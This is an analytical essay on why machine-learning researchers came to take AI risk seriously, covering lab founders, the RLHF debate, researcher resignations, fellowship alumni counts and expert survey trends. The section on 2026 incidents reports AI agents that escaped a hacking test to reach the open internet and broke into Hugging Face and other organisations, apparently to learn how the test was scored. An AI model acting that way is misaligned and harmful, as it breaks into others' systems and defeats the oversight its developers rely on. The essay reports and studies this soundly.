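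Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's book. In an email to Musk that May, later made public through a lawsuit, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December.

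In February 2023, Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many of OpenAI's people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling one of his harshest critics, so "more than anyone else" deserves little weight. But he witnessed OpenAI's founding firsthand, and Thiel's investment in DeepMind supports the claim about its funding.

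MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021, and that it has presented itself as the more safety-minded developer ever since. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Fortune in 2023 that the group had believed models would keep improving as developers gave them more computing power, but that this would not be enough without work on alignment or safety. Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) adds that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to such models to study them.

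These founders might have built AI companies anyway. Hassabis had wanted to create general AI since his youth, and a worried founder has every reason to play down his ambition. But Legg and Altman wrote about their fears before their companies had much to gain from them. At the time, the risk argument had almost no standing in machine learning, so its later prestige cannot explain why they took it seriously.

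Whether another careful company makes the world safer depends on how much it speeds up the race to build superhuman AI. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful company gets there first and 20 per cent if a careless one does, and that careful companies have a 30 per cent chance of being first. The overall risk is 17 per cent. If a new careful company raises that 30 per cent to 50, the risk falls to 15 per cent. But if the extra competition also leaves everyone less time for safety work, and this adds three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 18 per cent, which is higher than it was without the company. These figures are invented, and a founder's estimates of the real ones may be biased by his wish to run the company.

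### Mechanize

In April 2025 three former employees of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, started a company called Mechanize. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced that they wanted to enable the full automation of the economy. Mechanize makes simulated workplace tasks on which AI developers can train their systems. Open Philanthropy had been a major funder of Epoch, and people in the safety community relied on Epoch's data, so some of them felt that money meant to reduce the risk from AI had paid to train people who would increase it.

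Erdil and Barnett already openly doubted the more alarming forecasts while they were at Epoch, before they helped found Mechanize. Barnett has argued that slowing AI down would deprive people alive today of the longer and healthier lives it could bring. Mechanize has also argued that full automation is inevitable and that people can only choose how soon it comes. But a person who thinks an outcome is inevitable stops asking how much their own work contributes to it, and if enough capable people reason this way, they can bring it about.

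Epoch's staff learned a lot about how fast AI was improving and what limited its progress. That knowledge is useful both for preparing for powerful AI and for deciding what to build next. Funding for safety can therefore produce expertise in capabilities even if nobody changes their mind about the danger.

### The dispute over human feedback

Safety research can speed up commercial AI even if the researchers never change jobs. In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" with five colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Amodei. They wanted to train systems towards goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the system was trained to behave in ways that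 this model scored highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

OpenAI went on to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models. In its 2022 InstructGPT paper, human raters preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which used a similar method, came out that November and set off a surge of investment. Critics within the safety community concluded that alignment researchers had removed one of the main obstacles to selling language models.

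Christiano answered them in January 2023 in "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research". He argued that RLHF mattered little to the companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. Holding it back might also have hidden how capable the models already were, so progress would have come later but more suddenly. He also thought researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study harder cases, such as systems whose actions people can't evaluate. He did not claim that all work on RLHF was good for safety.

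The InstructGPT results partly support both sides. Training on human demonstrations alone made GPT-3's answers much more popular, as Christiano's argument requires, but human feedback improved them further. The results cannot show how much longer the industry would have taken, without RLHF, to produce a chatbot that the public loved. If the delay would have been a few months, the world lost only that much time to prepare, and the research RLHF made possible could easily justify the loss. A delay of several years would make the critics' case much stronger. Both Christiano and the critics who had long argued for a different kind of research had a personal stake in the answer.

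His point about other developers is the more persuasive part of the defence, since companies selling chatbots would have had a strong incentive to find out which answers customers liked. But it also weakens the case for the research, because if companies would soon have developed the method anyway, safety researchers gained only a head start on the harder problems.

### Leaving capabilities research

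People have also moved from capabilities research to safety work since the beginning. When Yudkowsky founded his institute, he wanted to bring about superintelligent AI as quickly as possible, and only later came to think this would probably be fatal. Connor Leahy helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, and now campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Bengio turned his research towards safety after 2023 and in 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to design AI systems without goals of their own.

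John Schulman's career shows how hard such moves can be to classify. He co-founded OpenAI and worked on the training methods behind ChatGPT. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, saying that he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment. About six months later he left Anthropic and joined Thinking Machines, a new company that builds AI models. Someone counting announcements would record one move towards safety and one away from it, without learning whether his daily work or his beliefs changed either time.

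Coxon's departure is better documented. He spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined in 2026 because he considered it more cautious. He resigned on 8 September, and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry. He therefore left capabilities research without moving into technical safety research.

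Two things make Jacob Coxon's sincerity easier to believe. He left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. He also had no history as a campaigner. A former OpenAI colleague described him to Hindustan Times as a "normal researcher", and he was not a major figure among safety advocates in San Francisco.

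Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake for civilisation. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first", as quoted in The Straits Times, because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He called Anthropic's approach a "hubristic gamble" that people should not be deciding on in a company's chat system, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

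If Coxon is right, Anthropic's employees take the risk argument more seriously than OpenAI's, yet Anthropic is racing about as hard. Teaching more of OpenAI's engineers about the danger might then give them Anthropic's reason for continuing. That reason isn't necessarily bad, but it makes belief in the argument a poor guide to what a researcher will do.

He had less experience of Anthropic to draw on for this contrast, having worked there for only four months. He also told Axios that he had not personally seen the company compromise on safety to keep ahead of rivals. The employees' letter of July 2026 provides some independent support for the difference, since the share of staff who signed it was about three times as large at Anthropic as at OpenAI. But some OpenAI employees are worried too. Jason Wolfe, a member of its technical staff, called the current pace "frankly terrifying" in one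 of the posts Zeteo collected. Anthropic also attracts people who are already concerned, so the difference may reflect whom each company hires more than what people learn there.

Evan Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic, said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc thinks the two men reached opposite conclusions about the same argument, that a company which stops will lose the lead to someone less worried. They disagree about what one company can achieve in a race, and ML expertise does little to settle that question. Coxon thinks no company can build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, and he is optimistic that companies could agree to slow down.

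People probably leave the industry more often than the news suggests. Alberto points out that reporters would rather cover moves between companies, such as Andrej Karpathy's from OpenAI to Anthropic, than people leaving AI for good. He says many people have left for Coxon's reasons but gives no count.

### Where fellowship alumni work

The best available data on people who have trained in safety research come from the MATS fellowship. In 2024 it surveyed participants in its first four programmes, and 72 (46 per cent) replied. Of those who replied, 78 per cent were working on alignment, either in a job or independently, and one person was working on capabilities.

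Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, published a fuller count in 2025, using the LinkedIn profiles and personal websites of 242 of the 292 people who had finished the programme before that year. About 80 per cent were working on AI safety and 10 per cent on capabilities, though he estimated that only about six of those in capabilities were at frontier companies, which build the most capable models. The share in capabilities was about seven times as high as in the earlier survey. Some of the increase may have come from later cohorts or people changing jobs, but alumni working on capabilities may also have been less willing to answer a safety programme's questionnaire. Searching public profiles avoids that problem, but someone at MATS has to judge what each job involves.

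That decision is hardest at the AI companies. According to Kidd, 27 per cent of the alumni in safety worked for profit-making organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This group is about 22 per cent of all the alumni he traced. Counting all of them as capabilities workers would put safety's share at 58 per cent and capabilities' share at 32 per cent. That would overcount capabilities workers, because some of these firms do only safety research, but it shows how much the result depends on how these alumni are classified.

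Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of Claude, its AI model, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. This work is highly relevant to the concern that AI systems will acquire the wrong goals. But a dependable and likeable character also makes Claude a better product, and Anthropic spends part of its revenue on more capable models. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours faced the same difficulty in 2024, when forum users urged it to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI. It kept advertising those it considered relevant to safety or security, which assumes that a job's effect depends mainly on the role rather than the employer.

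Even a resignation can be misleading evidence of movement from capabilities research to safety work. Joe Benton left Anthropic in August 2026, a few weeks before Coxon, and gave a warning much like Coxon's. Hindustan Times reports that he went from Anthropic's safety team to METR, an AI research organisation that tests what models can do, so he had been doing safety work all along.

### What the counts would have to show

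Even if every label were correct, these counts would lack a comparison group, as the BlueDot figures do. Suppose 100 newcomers take a course on AI risk, and we also know what they would have done if they had never heard of the subject.

| | Safety | Capabilities | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the course | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Without the course | 2 | 12 | 86 |
| Effect of the course | +28 | +8 | −36 |

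Of the 20 people who went into capabilities, 12 would have done so anyway, and the course added seven safety researchers for every two it added to capabilities. A critic who saw only the first row would count just three safety researchers for every two capabilities researchers. With a different baseline, the course could look worse. If none of the 100 would otherwise have gone into capabilities, the course would be responsible for all 20.

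The totals also don't show how many people moved in each direction. The course may have turned five of the 12 future capabilities researchers towards safety, in which case it must have drawn 13 other people into capabilities for the total to reach 20.

Whether the course did more good than harm depends on how much harm an extra capabilities researcher does compared with the good an extra safety researcher does. If the two are equal, the 28 extra safety researchers and 8 extra capabilities researchers amount to a net gain of 20 safety researchers. If the harm is five times as great as the good, they amount to a net loss of 12. The course breaks even if the harm is three and a half times the good.

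People who would give little weight to additions to capabilities research point to the relative size of the two fields. Adding 28 people to roughly 600 technical safety workers increases their number by nearly 5 per cent. Adding eight to the roughly 16,000 authors contacted for ESPAI in 2024 increases that number by 0.05 per cent, and the list leaves out many company engineers. A worried person in a capabilities team can also argue for caution from within, or warn the public with more authority than an outsider. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News, and his three years of building models were a large part of the reason. Supporters of Anthropic similarly argue that the company has done more alignment research than a company in its place would have done, and that it is more likely to support a slowdown.

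People who would give capabilities a high weight reply that faster progress leaves every safety researcher less time. Safety results also help only if companies use them, and some, like RLHF, speed up capabilities as well. The hope that a worried insider will speak up should also count for less, because Coxon did so only after three years of building more capable models. In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities, and their anonymous answers conflicted.

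Averages also hide how unequal people's influence is. If one in a thousand of the people whom the argument draws into capabilities founds a company that does 5,000 times as much harm as a typical safety researcher does good, that person alone raises the average harm to five times that good, enough to make the course in the example do more harm than good. An exceptional safety researcher could have the opposite effect. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI encountered the risk argument years before MATS existed, so surveys of fellowship alumni leave out the people who may matter most to this calculation.

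## Whether AI progress and incidents explain the change better

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI took the risk argument seriously when it had almost no standing in machine learning. Most ML researchers who came to share their concern did so later, after AI systems had improved enormously. This suggests that AI progress, rather than the argument's higher standing, may have changed their minds. As systems improved, an argument about very capable machines began to look less speculative, and researchers may have come to think better of both the argument and the people who had been making it. The argument's standing and researchers' belief in it would then have risen together without either causing the other.

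In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, an academic AI researcher, gives a first-hand account that fits this explanation. At a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California, the person next to him at the table began by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. Academics had avoided such talk since the AI winters, and the question took him aback. In October 2026 he attended an event held by FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, where he joined a group discussing when it would be acceptable to let AI systems build their own successors. He writes that academics are still a little more cautious than others about the future, but that AI can already do so much that they hardly need to speculate.

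Conitzer attributes the change to what AI can do. But AI safety had also become a far more respectable topic by 2026, and people are poor judges of how much respectability affects them. He adds that some AI researchers now expect machines to surpass people at every cognitive task soon, yet seem to live as they did before. So progress can change researchers' beliefs without changing what they do.

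Belief in AI safety's arguments can also raise the field's status, so a graph on which the two rise together can't show which rose first. A researcher who becomes worried for her own reasons may review safety papers more generously, invite safety researchers to speak and sign public statements, all of which make the subject more respectable. Hinton and Bengio are the clearest examples. Both said that the abilities of AI systems had changed their minds, and their prestige could help the cause only after that. Their support may then have persuaded others, so status could still matter for less famous researchers.

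### The order of the changes

The ESPAI surveys offer a rough test, because researchers' priorities, forecasts and fears changed at different times.

| Change in researchers' answers | 2016 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more priority for safety research | +19 points | +2 points | +2 points |
| Date with an even chance of HLMI | 1 year earlier | 13 years earlier | 5 years earlier |
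| Median chance of an extinction-level outcome | Unchanged at 5% | Unchanged at 5% | 5% to 10% |

Until 2022, support for safety research rose sharply while the forecast and the median risk hardly changed. (AI Impacts later corrected the 2022 forecast from 2059 to 2060.) Over the next two years, the forecast date moved 18 years closer and the median risk doubled, but support for safety research barely changed. AI safety's standing may have changed researchers' priorities in the first period, and AI progress may have changed their beliefs in the second, but the timing alone doesn't establish this.

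However, AI can advance while the forecast date stays about the same. Grace (2022) points out in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that HLMI was 45 years away in the 2016 forecast and 37 years away in the 2022 one. AI had advanced about as fast as researchers expected, so they had no reason to change the date, but it was now eight years nearer. Someone who thought in 2016 that it was too early for safety research could have changed her mind just because HLMI was closer. Changes in the forecast date therefore reflect how much progress surprised researchers, and progress they expected could still have raised support for safety research.

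Within the second period, the forecast moved most between 2022 and 2023, when fear of catastrophe did not clearly rise. The mean answer to the general question about extinction rose from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent, according to Grace and colleagues. When the question specified that people would be unable to control AI, the mean fell slightly, from 20.5 to 19.4 per cent. The median doubled a year later, when the forecast moved much less. The surveys do not show fear rising in step with surprise, though researchers may have needed time to absorb what a nearer date implied.

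Researchers also did not change their minds about what would happen after HLMI arrived. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median estimates were a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession by then. AI progress, or the publicity around it, led researchers to expect HLMI sooner, but not to expect more abrupt change once it arrived.

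Even the 13-year jump may not be due to progress alone. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would manage 32 specific tasks, and between 2022 and 2023 the expected dates moved earlier by only one year on average. For 11 tasks they moved later. Respondents expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates could not have moved by 13. But the tasks also moved less in proportion, since the wait for HLMI shrank by about a third and the waits for the tasks by much less. Researchers may have seen something in ChatGPT and GPT-4 that mattered more for general ability than for any one task. Or the open letters and headlines of 2023 may have made it less embarrassing to give an early date, in which case the subject's rising respectability affected the figure that is supposed to measure progress.

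### Wording, newcomers and a ceiling

Respondents may also have come to understand "AI safety research" differently, which could have produced the pattern. In 2016 the phrase might have reminded an ML author of Bostrom, while by 2022 it could have reminded her of a colleague's paper on robustness. Some of the extra support would then be for a different kind of work. A change in the survey's wording is an unlikely cause, since AI Impacts kept its definition of safety research the same from 2016 to 2022 and tested the one later addition.

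The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues can't show exactly when support rose. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that the 2019 team reworded many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For the same reason, the team's low risk estimate of 2 per cent may not be a real dip.

Changes in who answered the survey cannot account for the whole shift in the forecast. In the largest regional difference Grace and colleagues report, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. Even if the sample had changed from none of these respondents to only these respondents, the forecast would have moved by 11 years, but it moved by 13 in fourteen months.

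Newcomers are harder to rule out as an explanation for the rise in support. In 2023 the median respondent had spent only five years in their main area of AI. If that was also true in 2022, about half of that year's respondents had entered their area since the 2016 survey. If support among the more experienced half was still 49 per cent, support among the newcomers would have to be 87 per cent to bring the total to 68. A gap that large should be obvious in a comparison of junior and senior researchers. Grace and colleagues found that estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome differed little by seniority. This makes a 38-point gap in support for safety research seem unlikely, though the two groups could agree about the risk and still differ in their support for the research.

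It isn't clear that the rise in support slowed after 2022. Support had risen 19 points in six years, or about three points a year, and at that rate it would have reached 76 per cent by the end of 2024. The survey found 72, but only 263 people answered the question in 2022, so sampling error could easily account for the difference. If the rise did slow, a ceiling might explain it, since some researchers will never want more safety research and perhaps most of the others already did.

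Respondents judge against the present amount of safety research, which also grew, so a researcher who had wanted a modest increase might have got it and stopped asking for more. If about 70 per cent still wanted more, the amount they wanted had probably grown.

So researchers' priorities and beliefs can't be neatly separated, because support for AI safety may have kept rising after 2022 and a small shift in answers was enough to double the median risk estimate. Two results are more secure. Support rose a great deal before 2022, even though the pace of AI had not surprised researchers, so the rising status of AI safety may have contributed. When the pace did surprise them, in 2023, they did not become clearly more afraid, which is some evidence against the idea that progress alone changed their view of the danger.

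### The incidents of 2026

Since then, AI progress has given researchers incidents to react to as well as a nearer date. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the break-in at the time, and that hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

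The agents got around restrictions and gained unauthorized access just to understand a test, much as the risk argument predicts. An ML researcher can weigh that evidence whatever she thinks of the safety community, and a report from the company at fault is hard to dismiss as advocacy.

She could still reasonably keep her old opinion. OpenAI contained the agents, so the incident does not show that people could lose control permanently. Critics who expect such faults to appear in weaker systems, while engineers can still fix them, might even feel vindicated. Conitzer considers the risk to cybersecurity undeniable after the hacking incidents, but notes that people still disagree about how much to blame the AI and how much to blame those who instructed it and set up its environment.

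AI has also begun to speed up AI research, much earlier than many researchers had expected. In 2023, ESPAI's respondents expected it to take another 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality ML paper. Three years later, Conitzer writes that AI produces research papers from scratch, although they are often poorly written. As an ordinary user, he also asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could. It did the whole job from a single prompt and tried many improvements when he asked for them. The model it made was small and not very good. Conitzer thinks this mostly showed that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps by itself, not that it can find radically new ideas.

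Researchers' reactions to all this are poorly documented. In late November 2026, the 2024 round was still the latest on AI Impacts' list of ESPAI surveys, so the best series has no data from after the incidents. In the small Cybernews poll that October, 26 per cent thought that AI systems could already improve themselves with little human involvement. According to Playtech, 30 per cent found it very plausible that such a system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 per cent found it not at all plausible. These figures are high, but nobody had put the same questions to a similar group before July.

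The incidents did not produce agreement. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give a number.

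An earlier experiment suggests why a single event may change few minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant subjects, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly people with outstanding forecasting records, gave 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for developments before 2030 that would most change their minds. Neither side moved much towards the other, and they expected one of the most informative developments they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Most ML researchers have thought less about the subject than these participants, so a dramatic event might affect them more.

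The incidents also raised AI safety's standing. Insider.gr reported that the people who predict disaster had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, and that their fears reached the public only after the summer's disclosures. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) records that on 21 September an international scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief to an incident that had caused many of these concerns. By then the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace. A researcher who became more worried that autumn could have been reacting to the break-in, to eminent people's responses to it, or to both.

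### Persuasion or replacement

Research on other sciences offers some guidance on how fields change. The physicist Max Planck claimed that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active in research, and used the similarity between articles to map the small subfields each had worked in. They then compared how the number of new papers in those subfields changed after the death with how it changed in similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

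After a star died, former collaborators published less in the subfield, while everyone else published 8 per cent more on average. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited and often came from people new to the subfield. Few of the stars could have blocked outsiders through journals or grant committees. Newcomers seem to have stayed away for subtler reasons, such as reluctance to challenge a leading figure in that person's own area, and fewer entered subfields where the star's close colleagues remained influential.

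The strength of this design is that the deaths were not caused by anything happening in the subfields. Hinton, however, changed his mind in 2023 because of progress that every other ML researcher could see too, so comparing the field before and after his announcement would mix up his influence with that of ChatGPT.

The result suggests that eminent people can shape a field by affecting who enters it, without persuading anyone. If the same happens in machine learning, the dismissive attitude of its leaders in the 2010s may have kept students away from safety research, and more may have entered because two of those leaders changed their minds. But an effect of 8 per cent is very small compared with the growth in safety papers at the main conferences since 2019. Azoulay and colleagues also counted publications, which are weak evidence of belief. And machine learning grows so fast that, even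 if no established researchers die, newcomers can outnumber them within a few years.

Scientists sometimes change their minds in large numbers. Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978), in *Planck's Principle*, studied how quickly British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether they had accepted it ten years later. The change therefore did not come mainly from younger scientists replacing older ones, but the study does not show whether Darwin's evidence or his supporters' prestige persuaded them.

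### Studies that could separate the causes

An experiment could measure the influence of both names and evidence. A famous ML researcher and an unknown one would write a short statement of the risk argument together, so that either name could honestly appear on it, as in the finance-paper experiment. Half the readers, chosen at random, would see the famous name and half the unknown one. A separate random half would also read a factual account of the Hugging Face break-in. All readers would then estimate the risk and say whether they wanted more safety research. With 1,580 readers, the number of respondents in the 2024 ESPAI, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about seven percentage points between the two names. To measure action as well, the experimenters could offer readers something that takes time, such as a place at a workshop.

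A future study could also adapt a method that hides people's status. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. The experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues chose this procedure partly because anonymity limits conformity and deference to status. If the new study showed a random half of its participants the name of the person behind each reason, any extra movement towards eminent people's views in that half would be due to their names.

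Experiments of this kind last about an hour, but status presumably influences people over years, so researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly to study it. The *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* already does this with experts, forecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares forecasts that 264 experts and forecasters made in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. They predicted how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose by only 0.2, but 15 per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 per cent lowered it by more than one level. Two surveys of different people would have shown the small rise in the average but not most of the individual changes behind it.

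A similar panel of ML researchers could be asked every few months when they expect HLMI, how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they respect the people who work on safety. If standing changes beliefs, a person's respect should tend to rise before their risk estimate does. The opposite order would point to reverse causation, and if progress causes both changes, the HLMI date should move first. A panel running in July 2026 would have been especially valuable, because the break-in became public weeks before most of the eminent warnings. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the institute questioned its panel about catastrophic risks from AI shortly beforehand, so repeating those questions would at least give a comparison for that group. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the results of Saeri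 and colleagues a week after the news of the break-in, but the experts in that study had answered months earlier. They could also be asked again.

Panel surveys have weaknesses too. Estimating the risk of extinction twice a year may lead members to think about it more, and the least interested members will tend to drop out. News about AI also reaches everyone at once, which makes it hard to separate its effect from the effects of other changes in the same months.

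Comparing subfields would help with the last problem. Language models transformed machine translation and the study of how trained models work equally thoroughly, but the safety community has recruited far more in the second field. Suppose the share of researchers who give catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance rose from 40 to 55 per cent among those who study trained models, and from 40 to 50 per cent among translation researchers. Progress and general news would account for ten percentage points of the first rise, and contact with the safety community for the other five.

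That calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The safety community may have chosen areas where people were already becoming receptive, which would make its influence look too large. Surveys from before the recruitment began could reveal this. A better test would be for organisations that send speakers to university departments to list willing hosts and choose at random which ones to visit in the first year. Surveying researchers at all the departments before and after that year would show what contact with the community adds, since AI would have advanced equally for visited and unvisited departments.
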